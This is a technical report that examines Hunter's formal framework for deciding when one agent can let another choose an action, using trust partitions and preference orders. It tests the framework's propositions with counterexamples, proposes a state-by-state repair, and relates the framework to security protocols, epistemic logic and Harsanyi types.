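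To predict what B will do, A needs to know B's preferences and have some idea of which states B can tell apart. Suppose A is sure that the state is s but doesn't trust B to tell s from t. For all A knows, B might act as if the state were t and choose the action it likes best there, so A has to consider B's ranking of actions at t as well as at s.

Hunter expresses this by widening A's belief state, much as A earlier widened a report from B. The widened belief state contains every state that shares a cell with one that A thinks possible:

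K_A(Π) = {s : s is in the same cell of Π as some s′ ∈ K_A}.

The trust structure for A with respect to B is the set of B's rankings at those states:

Γ_A(B) = {<ᴮₛ : s ∈ K_A(Π)}.

The widening matters even when two agents want the same things. Suppose A knows that it is raining and the skylight is shut, so A's belief state contains only {R}. B has exactly the same preferences as A but works in a windowless basement, and A doesn't trust B to tell wet weather from dry. The states {R} and ∅ are then in one cell, so the widened belief state contains both. B would keep the skylight shut at {R} but open it at ∅, and opening it now would leave A with a wet floor. A therefore has reason to keep control of the skylight.

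In the snack example, suppose Alice is certain that there is yogurt and no candy, so her belief state contains only {Y}. Widening adds {C}, so the trust structure has two rankings, one from {Y}, with yf at the top, and one from {C}, with every action tied. If Alice is instead certain that there is candy and no yogurt, widening adds {Y} to {C}, and the trust structure is the same.

Hunter describes the ranking from {C} differently, saying that Betty prefers to eat the candy with her fingers. But under the effects Hunter specified, candy makes no mess with or without a spoon, so a Betty who cares only about mess should be indifferent. Hunter may have been picturing a Betty who mistakes the candy for yogurt and uses her fingers in the hope of making a mess. But the definition ranks her actions at {C} by what they would do to candy, so her mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

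### Support

If the two structures are identical, Hunter would expect A and B to choose the same actions, and A can let B choose. Usually they are not identical, and then A needs a test for whether B's choice will be acceptable. Hunter's test is a relation called support. Let M₁ and M₂ be sets of rankings of actions, and K a set of states. M₂ supports M₁ in K, written M₂ ⇒_K M₁, if the following holds for every state s in K:

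Among the actions that an agent can execute at s, the most preferred action in each ranking in M₂ is also the most preferred in each ranking in M₁.

To decide whether to delegate to B, A checks whether Γ_A(B) supports Γ(A). Hunter's propositions leave out the set K, but A's own belief state is the natural choice for it. The test uses only the top of B's rankings, which is sensible because B will carry out only one action and A expects it to be B's favourite. If several actions tie as B's favourite, A should check them all, since B might pick any of them.

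Suppose Alice is certain there is yogurt. Betty can eat it with her fingers or with a spoon, and her ranking from {Y} puts fingers first. Alice ranks fingers last, so support fails and Alice should not let Betty choose. If Alice is certain there is candy, Betty has the same two options, but Alice doesn't mind which she picks. Support then holds whatever Betty prefers, so the slip about candy does not affect the outcome. Hunter reaches both verdicts informally before defining support.

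In Alice's original belief state, all four mess-free states are possible, so support fails because the snack might be yogurt. She has to find out what the snack is before she can leave the decision to Betty.

Hunter also remarks that if there are no spoons, Alice might not want Betty to have a free choice of snacks. The definition fits this remark when both snacks are present, because Betty would choose the yogurt and Alice the candy. But when there is only yogurt, support holds. Eating it with fingers is the only action left, so it ranks first for both of them, and Alice counts as trusting Betty even though Betty will make a mess. Alice could not have prevented the mess by choosing for her. Support only compares B's choice with the other actions on the list, so it does not guarantee a good outcome. If Alice would rather put the yogurt back in the fridge, that action has to be on the list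 too.

Refining the partition can add support but never remove it. A finer partition gives a widened belief state that is the same or smaller, and so a trust structure with the same rankings or fewer. Every ranking in the trust structure has to pass the test, so removing rankings cannot cause a failure. If A can already let B choose, A still can after learning that B is competent on further questions.

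### Three propositions

Hunter states three results about support.

**Proposition 1.** For any action scenario involving A and B, if Γ(A) = Γ_A(B), then Γ_A(B) ⇒ Γ(A).

The idea is that if B's possible rankings are the same as A's, B will choose as A would. Hunter does not find this surprising and thinks any reasonable notion of trust over action should have this property.

**Proposition 2.** If Π is the unit partition, then Γ_A(B) ⇒ Γ(A) if and only if <ᴬ and <ᴮ are identical on {a(s) : a ∈ Act, s ∈ K_A}.

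With the unit partition, widening adds no states. A has no doubts about what B can tell apart, so the condition depends only on whether they want the same things. They need to agree only about the states that some action could bring about from a state A thinks possible. In the snack example, the actions lead from the four mess-free states to five of the eight states: ∅, {C}, {Y}, {M} and {C, M}. Alice and Betty could disagree about the other three without affecting the condition.

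**Proposition 3.** If Π is the trivial partition, then Γ_A(B) ⇒ Γ(A) if and only if the set of maximal elements of <ᴮ is the set of <ᴬ-maximal elements of {a(s) : a ∈ Act, s ∈ K_A}.

The trivial partition widens any belief state to the set of all states, so A must be prepared for B to act as if any state were the actual one. Hunter explains that A can trust such a B only if B's favourite states overall happen to be the ones A likes best among the reachable outcomes. B would then be aiming at something A wants, whatever B believes the situation to be.

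Hunter regards the two partitions as extremes and the cases between them as the interesting ones, but proves nothing about those.

### Trusted third parties

The paper's practical application is to security protocols in which two parties rely on a third. Hunter calls the example Simple Identity:

1. The sender gives the third party, T, the recipient's public identifier.
2. T gives the sender a key, K, for encrypting messages to the recipient.
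3. The sender encrypts their own identifier with K and gives the result to the recipient.

For this to work, the sender must believe that T has the right key, and the recipient must trust T to act on their behalf. T decides who gets the key, so the recipient is the truster and T is the trustee.

Older protocol logics tend to take this kind of trust as an assumption. BAN logic, which Burrows, Abadi and Needham introduced in 1989, has sentences of the form "P controls X". Hunter and Delgrande (2007), in *Belief Change and Cryptographic Protocol Verification*, explain that this means P is an authority on X and others should trust P about it. Hunter's framework would instead derive trust in T from what T wants and what the recipient trusts T to know.

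Hunter fits a protocol into an action scenario by using facts of the form "this agent has this message" and actions of the form "this agent sends this message to that agent". If the first agent has the message, the second has it afterwards, and everything else stays the same. Even Simple Identity, with three agents and four messages (the key, the two identifiers and the encrypted one), has twelve facts and therefore 4,096 states.

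This setting is simpler than the usual one in protocol analysis. In Hunter and Delgrande's earlier model, an agent who sends a message can't specify who receives it, because an intruder may intercept anything, so sending a message from a given state can lead to several states. Hunter's rule for ranking actions requires a(s) to be a single state, so it would need some change to apply there. The 2016 paper explicitly leaves intruders aside and addresses only whether trusting the third party is rational in the first place.

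When several agents might ask for the recipient's key, Hunter suggests a fairness constraint that T should treat any two agents equally if neither is on a blacklist. Hunter would impose this through the recipient's partition for T, by grouping into one cell the states that differ only in which permitted agent's identifier T holds. If T can't tell two callers apart, it can't favour one. But the partition is only the recipient's opinion of T, and T has to know who asked in order to reply. Within the model, merging these states can only add rankings to the trust structure, which may make T harder to trust without making it fairer.

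Hunter's argument about preferences works better. If the recipient and T care only about keeping messages away from blacklisted agents, the recipient can let T act, provided it also trusts T to know who is on the blacklist. Suppose the recipient knows that Carol is on it but doesn't trust T to know. The widened belief state then includes states in which Carol is a permitted caller, where T would be as willing to send the key to her as to anyone else. So T fails the test for the same reason as the agent in the basement, even though it wants exactly what the recipient wants.

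Hunter also analyses the third party using protocol correctness, adapted from Hunter (2013), *Revisiting the Epistemics of Protocol Correctness*. A protocol consists of a list of messages to be sent in order, a set of goal states, and a set of exchanges that must have taken place. It is correct if, from any starting state, every sequence of exchanges that contains a complete run of it ends in a goal state and includes all the required exchanges. Hunter (2013) questioned whether protocol verification needs a notion of knowledge, since in most cases "knowing" something means only that it is true in every run.

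For a protocol P that involves an agent X, Hunter writes P(X/Y) for the same protocol with Y in place of X. The substitution is safe if Y sends the same messages in P(X/Y) as X sends in P. The recipient can trust T if T would send exactly what the recipient would have sent in the same circumstances. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because T might send something different that suits the recipient equally well.

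As written, though, the definition doesn't test anything about T. A protocol is a fixed list of messages, so changing the name beside a message doesn't change the message itself. In Simple Identity, T sends the key, and if the recipient takes over T's role, the recipient sends the same key. The definition would test T only if it compared what T would choose to send with what the recipient would choose, which again requires preferences and the trust partition. Hunter suggests that a full action scenario would make it possible to prove some substitutions safe, but leaves the details for future work.

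### Unfinished parts of the model

Hunter calls the paper preliminary and names several ways to relax support. One is to count how many of B's rankings match A's, by looking for isomorphisms (one-to-one matches that preserve the order) between the two structures or parts of them. A could then trust B if the structures are close enough. But a plain count would treat all mismatches alike, even if the only mismatch is in the state where the house floods. Another is to define a notion of dominance, under which one structure could reliably lead to better actions than another even if their top choices differ. At present, B fails the test whether it always picks A's second choice out of a hundred actions or always picks the worst.

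Hunter also proposes quantitative or probabilistic versions of support. These could take into account how likely each state is, but A would then need more than a preference order.

Each agent in the action scenario has a revision operator, but none of the definitions of trust over action uses it. Hunter keeps the operators for consistency with planned work on trusted action and belief revision together. The snack example suggests what they could add. Suppose Alice believes there is only yogurt, and Betty says there is only candy. Alice doesn't trust Betty on this question, so she widens the report to allow for either snack, still believes there is only yogurt, and still should not let Betty choose. If someone Alice trusts completely says there is only candy, she changes her mind and can then let Betty choose. The later papers by Booth and Hunter (2018) and Hunter (2024) return to trust in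 reports and do not address this combination.

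## Testing the definition of an acceptable choice

Hunter states the three propositions about support without proof. Examples with two or three actions show that all three are false as written. The examples and calculations below are original to this report.

### The umbrella

A is going out and doesn't know whether it is raining. The facts are R ("it is raining") and U ("A has the umbrella"), and A thinks ∅ and {R} are possible. A wants the umbrella only in the rain, so A's preference order, from best to worst, is ∅, {U}, {R, U}, {R}.

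| State | Taking it leads to | Leaving it leads to | A's top action |
|---|---|---|---|
| {R} | {R, U} | {R} | take |
| ∅ | {U} | ∅ | leave |

A's preference structure therefore contains two rankings, "take over leave" and "leave over take".

Suppose B has the same preferences as A and has looked out of the window, and A trusts B to draw every distinction. Support should hold by Proposition 1, because B's trust structure contains the same two rankings, and by Proposition 2, because their preferences are identical. But support requires the top action in each of B's rankings to be top in each of A's, and it fails because "take" is top in B's ranking from {R} but not in A's ranking from ∅. Under this definition, A should keep the decision, even though B would take the umbrella exactly when A would want it.

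Read literally, the definition compares what B would do in the rain with what A would want in dry weather. If the same actions are available in every state, B can pass only if some single action is best for A in all the states A thinks possible. A could then choose that action without knowing the weather, so A can delegate under this test only when A has no use for what B knows.

If B's preferences are the reverse of A's, B leaves the umbrella in the rain and takes it in dry weather, which is the worse action for A every time. B's rankings are "leave over take" from {R} and "take over leave" from ∅. These form the same set as A's rankings. The sets don't record which state each ranking came from, so Hunter would let B choose here, which isn't safe.

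Propositions 1 and 2 also conflict for the reversed B. Support holds by Proposition 1 because the sets are equal, but fails by Proposition 2 because the preferences differ. Neither condition depends on how we define support, so no new definition of support could make both propositions true.

### Three drinks

B is going to the kitchen to get a drink for A. A prefers tea, then coffee, then juice. B would prefer A to have tea, then juice, then coffee. A is certain that all three are available and trusts B to draw every distinction.

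B brings tea, A's favourite, so support holds. But Proposition 2 requires A and B to rank the reachable states identically, and they disagree about coffee and juice. That disagreement would matter only if the tea might have run out. If A thought that possible, A would have to allow for B bringing juice when A wanted coffee, and B would fail.

Proposition 2 is also too strict about outcomes that no agent can choose between. Suppose that in the umbrella example B loves the rain and ranks the states, from best to worst, {R, U}, ∅, {U}, {R}. B prefers a wet day with an umbrella to a dry day without one, and A prefers the reverse. But neither can choose the weather, and B still takes the umbrella exactly when it rains.

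### One button or two

A light has a single button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. B can press the button or wait. Both agents want the light on. A knows that it is off, but B is in another room and A doesn't trust B to know this, so both states are in one cell.

B's favourite state is "on", which is also A's favourite among the states B's action could bring about. The condition in Proposition 3 therefore holds, and A should be able to trust B. But if B acts as if the light were already on, B will wait and the light will stay off. Support correctly fails here because waiting comes first in one of B's rankings but not in A's.

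The same shared goal would be enough if the controls were instead two buttons, On and Off, and B had to press one of them. Pressing On leaves the light on whether it was on or off before, so B can choose correctly without knowing which.

The two buttons also provide a counterexample in the other direction. This version adds the fact "it is daytime", which neither button affects. A knows that it is night and the light is off, and trusts B to know neither. B likes day better than night and, at either time, prefers the light on. B's favourite state is a lit room in the daytime, which B cannot bring about, so the condition in Proposition 3 fails. But B would press On in all four states, which is what A wants, so support holds.

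### Matching the rankings state by state

The repair is to keep track of the state each ranking comes from. A can let B choose if the following holds for every state s that A thinks possible and every state t in the same cell as s:

Each action available at s that B ranks top at t is also top for A at s.

Here s is how things might really be, and t is how B might take them to be. "Top" means top among the actions available at s. If we write top_A(s) for A's top actions at s, and top_B(t | s) for the actions available at s that B would rank top if the state were t, the condition is

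top_B(t | s) ⊆ top_A(s), for every s in K_A and every t in the cell of s.

Hunter may have intended something like this. After defining support, Hunter describes it as making the two sets of rankings select the same actions in every state under consideration, which is closer to the repaired condition than to the definition itself.

The table applies both tests to the examples. The numbers in brackets refer to the propositions.

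| Example | Result expected from the propositions | Support as written | State-by-state test | Does B always choose well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, same preferences | pass (1, 2) | fail | pass | yes |
| Umbrella, reversed preferences | pass (1), fail (2) | fail | fail | no |
| Umbrella, B loves rain | pass (1), fail (2) | fail | pass | yes |
| Three drinks | fail (2) | pass | pass | yes |
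| One button | pass (3) | fail | fail | no |
| Two buttons, B likes daytime | pass (1), fail (3) | pass | pass | yes |

The repaired test keeps only some of the original comparisons, so any trustee who passes the original test also passes the repaired one. When A is certain of the state, the two tests are the same. The verdicts on Alice and Betty with a single known snack therefore do not change, and neither does the verdict for Alice's original belief state.

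Under the repaired test, and with the same actions available in every state, the propositions become:

- **Equal rankings.** If every ranking B might act on at s is the same as A's own ranking at s, for each s that A thinks possible, B passes.
- **Unit partition.** B passes if and only if, for each s that A thinks possible, B's favourites among the outcomes reachable from s are all among A's favourites from s.
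- **Trivial partition.** B passes if and only if every action that B would rank top in any state at all is top for A in every state A thinks possible.

In the last case, A again needs an action that is best in every state, so it gains only convenience from B. That is reasonable here, since A doesn't trust B to know anything.

If B shares A's preferences exactly, the repaired test also determines how much B has to know. Whenever A doesn't trust B to tell s from t, A's best actions at t must also be best at s. If A considers every state possible, the coarsest sufficient partition puts two states in the same cell exactly when they have the same best actions. To decide about the umbrella, B has to know whether it is raining but not how warm it is.

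### When the trustee doesn't mind

The repaired test covers every action that ties for the top of B's ranking, so an indifferent trustee fails whenever A cares.

Suppose B can see the weather and has no preference about umbrellas, so taking and leaving tie at the top of B's ranking in both states. In the rain A wants only "take", so B fails the definition, just like the B who wanted A to get wet. This is right if B would toss a coin, since A would go without an umbrella on half of rainy days. It seems too strict for a B who would do whatever A preferred.

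We could loosen the test and require only that one of B's top actions be acceptable, but then the coin-tosser would pass too. A better solution is to build the obligingness into B's preferences, so that whenever B would otherwise be indifferent, it ranks actions as A would. B then takes the umbrella in the rain and passes. But this is a further assumption about B, and A needs some reason to believe it.

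Ties can matter even when B shares A's goal. B has the two-button panel again, but can now also press neither button. If B believes the light is on, pressing On and doing nothing lead to the same state, so they tie. A knows that the light is off, so doing nothing is unacceptable to A, and B fails. A careful B would press On in case the light was off, but a ranking made at a single state can't account for the possibility that B is wrong about the light.

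Ties in A's ranking cause no such difficulty. If A doesn't care what happens at s, any choice by B is acceptable there, even a spiteful one.

### Actions that Betty can choose

The snack example has a problem that a better test doesn't solve. The list of actions includes "eat yogurt with fingers" and "eat candy with fingers". To choose between these, Betty would have to tell yogurt from candy, which Alice doesn't trust her to do.

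This can make the test give the wrong answer. Suppose Betty now dislikes a mess as much as Alice does and, other things being equal, wants the snack eaten. Alice cares only about the mess and is certain that the snack is yogurt. As before, trying to eat a snack that isn't there changes nothing.

- If Betty takes the snack for yogurt, her top action is "eat yogurt with a spoon", which Alice accepts.
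- If Betty takes it for candy, her top actions are "eat candy with fingers" and "eat candy with a spoon". There is no candy, so according to the transition system neither of these has any effect, and Alice accepts them as well.

Betty passes both versions of the test. But a child who mistakes yogurt for candy still puts her fingers in actual yogurt.

The remedy is to describe the actions in terms Betty can follow without knowing what the snack is. There is one bowl, and she can eat from it with her fingers or with a spoon.

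| State | Fingers lead to | Spoon leads to | Alice's top action | Betty's top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Y} | {M} | ∅ | spoon | spoon |
| {C} | ∅ | ∅ | either | either |

If Betty mistakes the yogurt for candy, she may use her fingers, which Alice doesn't want. Betty now fails, as she should. The verdicts for the original Betty, who enjoys making a mess, don't change.

With two snacks, the list of facts should record what is in each bowl, and the actions should name the bowl, as in "eat from the left bowl with fingers". Alice can then put "yogurt on the left, candy on the right" in the same cell as the reverse arrangement, which she could not do with the original facts.

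In general, B must be able to carry out each action on the list without drawing a distinction that A doesn't trust B to draw, and the same actions must be available throughout a cell. Game theory similarly requires a player to have the same moves in any two positions the player cannot tell apart. For the one-button light, "press the button" meets both requirements on the list, but "turn the light on" does not, because B would have to know whether the light was already on. If we listed "turn the light on" anyway and assumed that it always left the light on, B could pass the test without having any reliable way to turn the light on.

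How the actions are defined also matters for trusted third parties. In Hunter's message-passing model, each action names the sender, the receiver and the message. Suppose one of two permitted agents has asked the third party T for a key, T can't tell which, and both T and the recipient want the key to go to the one who asked. If T has to name the receiver, it may send the key to the wrong agent, so it fails the test. If T's options are instead to reply to whoever asked or to do nothing, it replies and passes, because the key reaches the right agent even though T doesn't know who that is.

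### Later work on the model

The British Columbia Institute of Technology's repository record for Hunter's paper shows no correction. Hunter's publication list, which runs to 2026, has no title that suggests a correction or further work on support. Most of the later trust papers on that list concern belief revision.

In 2025 Hunter returned to third parties in *Formal Reasoning About Trusted Third Party Protocols*, using a different logic, without preference orders or a test of support. The paper assumes that the third party means no harm and focuses on whether the others have reason to believe its reports. A third party counts as trusted on a set of facts if each of the two other parties trusts its reports about those facts and believes that the other does too.

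Hunter applies this logic to a four-message protocol in which T gives two agents a shared key, and finds no proof that the protocol works, even when T is trusted. Nothing connects the two messages that request the key with the two that deliver it, so an agent can't be sure the key it receives belongs to the current run.

The 2025 paper also derives the trust partition from what each agent can tell apart, instead of taking it as given. For a truster i and a reporter j, Hunter relates world w to world v if there is some world x such that i can't tell w from x and j can't tell x from v. This relation isn't always an equivalence relation, although the paper says it clearly is, so it doesn't always divide the worlds into proper cells. Suppose there are three worlds, i can't tell 1 from 2, j can't tell 2 from 3, and each can tell every other pair apart. World 1 is then related to 3 by way of 2,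 but 3 is not related to 1. The construction gives proper cells only if taking the two steps in the opposite order always connects the same worlds.

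## What the truster must assume about the other agent's mind

Even the state-by-state test requires A to know a lot about B. Hunter states two assumptions. The first is that A takes its own belief state to contain the actual state and knows nothing about B's starting beliefs. The second is that A knows B's preference order. Hunter leaves others unstated: A and B describe the world with the same list of facts, A knows what every action does, B always takes one of its top-ranked actions, and A's trust partition describes B accurately.

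### Starting beliefs

If A's belief state doesn't contain the actual state, B can pass the test and still do harm. Suppose Alice is certain that the bowl holds candy, but it holds yogurt. She would accept any way of eating candy, so Betty passes even if she enjoys making a mess. Widening adds yogurt as a state that Betty might act on, but it doesn't help because Alice still judges the result as if the snack were candy.

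If A is cautious, it could run the test on more states than it believes possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes models that distinguish an agent's hard information, which is never wrong, from its beliefs. The hard information leaves a set of states open, and the agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible of them. Alice could believe that the snack is candy and still test Betty on every state that Alice's hard information leaves open. Betty would then have to choose well even in states that Alice considers implausible.

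The test never uses B's starting beliefs, although Hunter gives Betty a belief state. Instead, A allows for B acting on any state in the cell, which can be too strict. In Hunter's example, Betty trusts Alice completely, so Alice could tell her that the snack is yogurt, and a Betty who dislikes messes would pick up the spoon. This Betty still fails the test because Alice's partition has yogurt and candy in one cell.

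The test can also be too lenient, because the ability to tell two states apart doesn't help an agent that hasn't looked. An assistant that can see the weather clearly may still be relying on yesterday's forecast. Starting beliefs also affect how an agent interprets an ambiguous observation, as with the adversary and the dead battery.

A could instead keep a list of belief states B might have. But if one of these contains both yogurt and candy, B's preference order doesn't determine what B will do, since the best action differs between the two.

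### Preferences the truster doesn't know

Hunter remarks that giving A only partial information about B's preferences would not require a significant change to the approach. This is true of the definition. Let P be the set of preference orders that A thinks B might have. A can let B choose if B would pass with every one of them:

top_<(t | s) ⊆ top_A(s), for every order < in P, every s in K_A and every t in the cell of s.

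The verdicts change much more. In Alice's original belief state, there may be candy, yogurt, both or neither. If she trusts Betty to recognise the snacks, only Betty's preferences are in doubt. Betty can eat whatever is there, with her fingers or a spoon, so her actions can lead to five states: ∅, {M}, {Y}, {C} and {C, M}.

There are 120 ways to rank five states without ties. To pass, Betty must rank ∅ above {M}, or she will make a mess when there is only yogurt. She must also rank at least one of {Y} and {C} above {C, M}, or she will make a mess when there are two snacks. Half of the rankings meet the first requirement, two-thirds meet the second, and 40 meet both. Alice has to rule out the other 80, because Betty fails if even one candidate ranking is bad.

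The most damaging candidate is the order in which all states tie. Betty is then indifferent rather than hostile, but she passes only where Alice is indifferent too. If Alice can't rule this order out, she can leave Betty alone with candy but not with yogurt.

Trust is harder to establish if Alice also doubts that Betty can recognise the snack. In the version with one bowl, eating candy with fingers or a spoon leads to the same state, so Betty is indifferent between them when she believes the snack is candy, whatever her preferences. As long as Alice thinks the snack might be yogurt, no preference order is enough for her to trust Betty, and learning more about Betty's tastes doesn't help.

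A rarely needs to know the whole preference order. If Alice trusts Betty to recognise the snacks, she only needs to know that Betty prefers any clean state to any messy one. Twelve of the 120 rankings fit that description, and all twelve pass, so Alice doesn't need to know which one is Betty's.

### Facts, effects and slips

A's list of facts also has to cover whatever B cares about. Suppose Betty cares whether she gets the red spoon or the blue one, and Alice's list doesn't mention colour. A clean table may then be good or bad for Betty depending on the spoon, so no single ranking of Alice's states describes Betty's preferences. Alice can add colour to the list or treat both rankings as candidates, but only if it has occurred to her that colour matters.

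A may also be unsure what an action does. If the spoon might be cracked, A can add "the spoon is cracked" to the list, so that each action again has one result in each state. Doubt about effects then becomes doubt about the state, which the model can already represent. In his work on games with incomplete information, John Harsanyi similarly argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs. In Hunter's model, each added fact doubles the number of states, and A has to decide whether it trusts B to know the new fact too, since Betty may think the spoon is sound when it isn't.

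Real agents also make mistakes. If A allows for B doing anything by accident, B can pass only where A is indifferent, as with the Betty who doesn't care. Probabilities give a more useful answer, but A then needs numerical losses as well as a ranking. Suppose a mess is a loss of 10 and washing a spoon is a loss of 1. If Betty means to use the spoon for yogurt but forgets one time in twenty, the average loss is 1.45, compared with 1 if she never forgets, and Alice might well accept that.

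Finally, A's trust partition may be mistaken. When in doubt, it is safer to merge cells, because a partition that is too coarse makes A turn down a competent agent, whereas one that is too fine may let an incompetent agent make the decision.

The state-by-state test requires only a list, for each state s, of the states B might act on when s is the actual one. These lists can overlap, so they don't have to form a partition. For example, A can allow for B misjudging the temperature of bathwater by a degree in either direction without concluding that B can't tell warm from scalding.

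### Confident error and known ignorance

"Betty can't tell yogurt from candy" can mean two things. In Hunter's reading, the snack may be yogurt while Betty acts as if it were candy, unaware that she might be wrong. In the other reading, Betty knows that she can't tell them apart.

Game theory usually adopts the second reading. Its information partitions, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1976, look just like trust partitions. A player knows something at a state if it is true throughout the cell containing that state. So whatever a player knows is true, and players who don't know something know that they don't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's models of players who have already decided, each player must also take the same action throughout a cell, because players know their own choices.

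Suppose that Betty shares Alice's costs, 10 for a mess and 1 for washing a spoon, and that the chance of yogurt is p. Using a spoon always costs 1. Using her fingers costs nothing with candy and 10 with yogurt, which averages 10p. If Betty knows that she can't tell which snack it is, she compares these costs and uses the spoon whenever p is above 0.1. The table gives the average cost for her and for two other versions of Betty.

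| Chance of yogurt | Betty recognises the snack | Betty knows she can't tell | Betty always takes it for candy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 (fingers) | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 (either) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (spoon) | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 (spoon) | 9 |

With an even chance of yogurt, the expected loss from the Betty who knows the limits of her knowledge is a fifth of that from the Betty who is sure it's candy. She also acts exactly as Alice would with no better information. But neither Betty passes the test if yogurt is possible, because the test considers only what Betty would do if she were sure of the state, and a Betty who is sure it's candy uses her fingers.

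An agent that knows its limits can't always be trusted. Suppose Alice can see that the snack is yogurt, but Betty can't and puts the chance at 0.05. Betty reasons correctly, but because her estimate is below 0.1, she uses her fingers and makes a mess. Alice's trust should therefore depend on whether Betty's own estimate is above or below 0.1.

An agent who knows its limits can also pass the test and then do something unacceptable. Suppose Betty has a third option, leaving the snack, and her own costs are these:

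| | Fingers | Spoon | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Yogurt | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Alice is certain the snack is candy and doesn't mind how Betty eats it, but she hates waste. Betty uses her fingers if she is sure it's candy and the spoon if she is sure it's yogurt. Alice accepts both, so Betty passes the test. But if Betty thinks candy and yogurt are equally likely, she expects a loss of 5 from using her fingers, 2.5 from using the spoon and 2 from leaving the snack. She therefore leaves it, although she would eat it if she knew which it was. The test doesn't cover this compromise, so the truster can't treat confident error as the worst case that covers all others.

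### Beliefs about beliefs

Hunter suggests dynamic epistemic logic as a better way to model an agent B whose beliefs differ from A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* defines it as the study of logics with operators for actions that transform a model. A formula [a]F means that F is true after the action a. Each model consists of possible worlds and specifies which worlds each agent considers possible from any given world. For example, Betty knows there is yogurt if there is yogurt in every world she considers possible. Alice knows that Betty knows this if Betty knows it in every world Alice considers possible, and knowledge about knowledge can be nested this way to any depth.

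*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) shows when this extra structure becomes necessary. A father has to collect his daughter's birthday present but doesn't know which of two post offices has it. A set of possible states, like A's belief state, is enough to represent his uncertainty. But if he wants to surprise her, he also has to plan around what she will see and what she will conclude from it.

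Actions can change what agents know without changing any other fact. In an example from de Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ayla flips a coin and hides the result from Blair. Blair sees that Ayla knows how the coin landed, but doesn't know herself. The same method works for the snack. Suppose Betty looks into the bowl while Alice watches from the door:

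1. Before Betty looks, there are two worlds, one with yogurt and one with candy. Neither agent can tell them apart.
2. There are two possible events. Betty sees yogurt, which can happen only if there is yogurt, or she sees candy, which can happen only if there is candy. Betty can tell these events apart and Alice can't.
3. The new worlds are the pairs of an old world and an event that can happen in it. An agent can't tell two pairs apart if they could tell apart neither the old worlds nor the events.

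Betty can now tell the two remaining worlds apart and Alice still can't, so Alice doesn't know what the snack is but knows that Betty does. If Betty shares Alice's preferences, Alice can leave the choice to her.

If Alice isn't sure whether Betty looked, she needs four worlds, because Betty may or may not have looked in the case of each snack. The facts about the table are the same in the two yogurt worlds, and only what Betty knows differs. Hunter's states record only the basic facts, so they can't represent this difference.

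Hunter doesn't adopt this logic because it would require too much computation for the intended applications, which are in security. The known results partly support this. De Haan and van de Pol show that model checking, which means deciding whether a formula is true in a given model, is PSPACE-complete for two agents, even with only three basic facts and actions that change nothing but knowledge. A computer can solve such problems with a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, may need exponential time.

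Planning, which involves deciding whether some sequence of the available actions leads to a goal, such as Alice knowing that Betty knows what the snack is, is harder still. This plan existence problem is undecidable in general, so no program can answer every case correctly. Achilleos (2026) proves in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that it remains undecidable for two or more agents even if actions change no basic facts and their preconditions never nest one agent's knowledge inside another's. For example, a precondition can be "Betty knows there is yogurt" but not "Alice knows that Betty knows there is yogurt".

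The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which starts with a set of dominoes, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The problem is to decide whether the dominoes have a match, meaning a sequence, with repeats allowed, that spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. No algorithm can solve it for every set. Achilleos turns any such set into a planning problem. Some actions add a domino by extending two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. Another action ends this stage, and further actions then remove matching symbols from the ends of the two chains. A plan can empty both chains exactly when the dominoes have a match.

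An algorithm can decide whether a plan exists if the preconditions and effects of actions concern only basic facts, but this can still take a great deal of computation. According to *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019), it takes exponential memory even for actions that change no basic facts. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) proposes reducing the computation in another way, by limiting how many levels of belief about belief the planning agent considers.

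These results are a problem for the logic mainly when A has to plan a series of private messages. They matter less for a single delegated choice, because A already has a model of the situation and only needs to check what B would do in each world. Model checking takes polynomial time when all messages are public announcements. Hunter's approach also takes a lot of computation, as the thousands of states in Simple Identity showed. Booth and Hunter note that trust partitions could be defined within dynamic epistemic logic, but leave this for future work.

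### Where the regress stops

With a single snack, Alice only needs to know what Betty believes about the bowl. She needs to know more when Betty's choice depends on Alice. If Betty wants to please Alice, she acts on what she thinks Alice wants, so Alice has to consider Betty's beliefs about Alice's preferences. If Alice will also put down a tablecloth when she expects Betty to eat with her fingers, Betty may choose according to what she thinks Alice expects. Alice then needs a belief about what Betty thinks she expects, and this chain of beliefs about beliefs has no obvious end.

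Each player's beliefs about the other's beliefs lead to what Harsanyi called an infinite regress of reciprocal expectations. In 1967–68 he proposed a compact way to represent it. Each player has one of several types, and each type has a probability for every combination of the basic facts and the other player's type. Since this holds for both players, a short table of these probabilities determines what each player believes, what each believes the other believes, and so on without end.

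Suppose Betty has two types. One is sure that the snack is yogurt, and the other puts the chance of yogurt at 5 per cent. Alice has only one type, with these probabilities:

| | Betty is sure it's yogurt | Betty thinks yogurt unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Candy | 0 | 0.38 |

Both types of Betty are certain that these are Alice's probabilities, because Alice has only one type. The higher levels of belief follow automatically. For example, Betty is certain that Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Betty is sure of yogurt.

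If Alice delegates, the Betty who is sure uses a spoon, and the other uses her fingers. Alice's average loss is then 0.60 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from insisting on a spoon. So Alice should let Betty choose, even though there is a small chance of a mess.

Alice needs joint probabilities for whether there is yogurt and whether Betty is sure of it. If she knew only that there was a 62 per cent chance of yogurt and a 60 per cent chance that Betty was sure of it, and treated the two as independent, she would put the chance that there is yogurt and Betty isn't sure of it at about 25 per cent. Delegation would then seem to cost 3.08. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give a similar reason for defining beliefs this way. Separate probabilities for what the other player will do and for what that player believes don't show whether the player's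 actions fit their beliefs, and so whether the player is rational.

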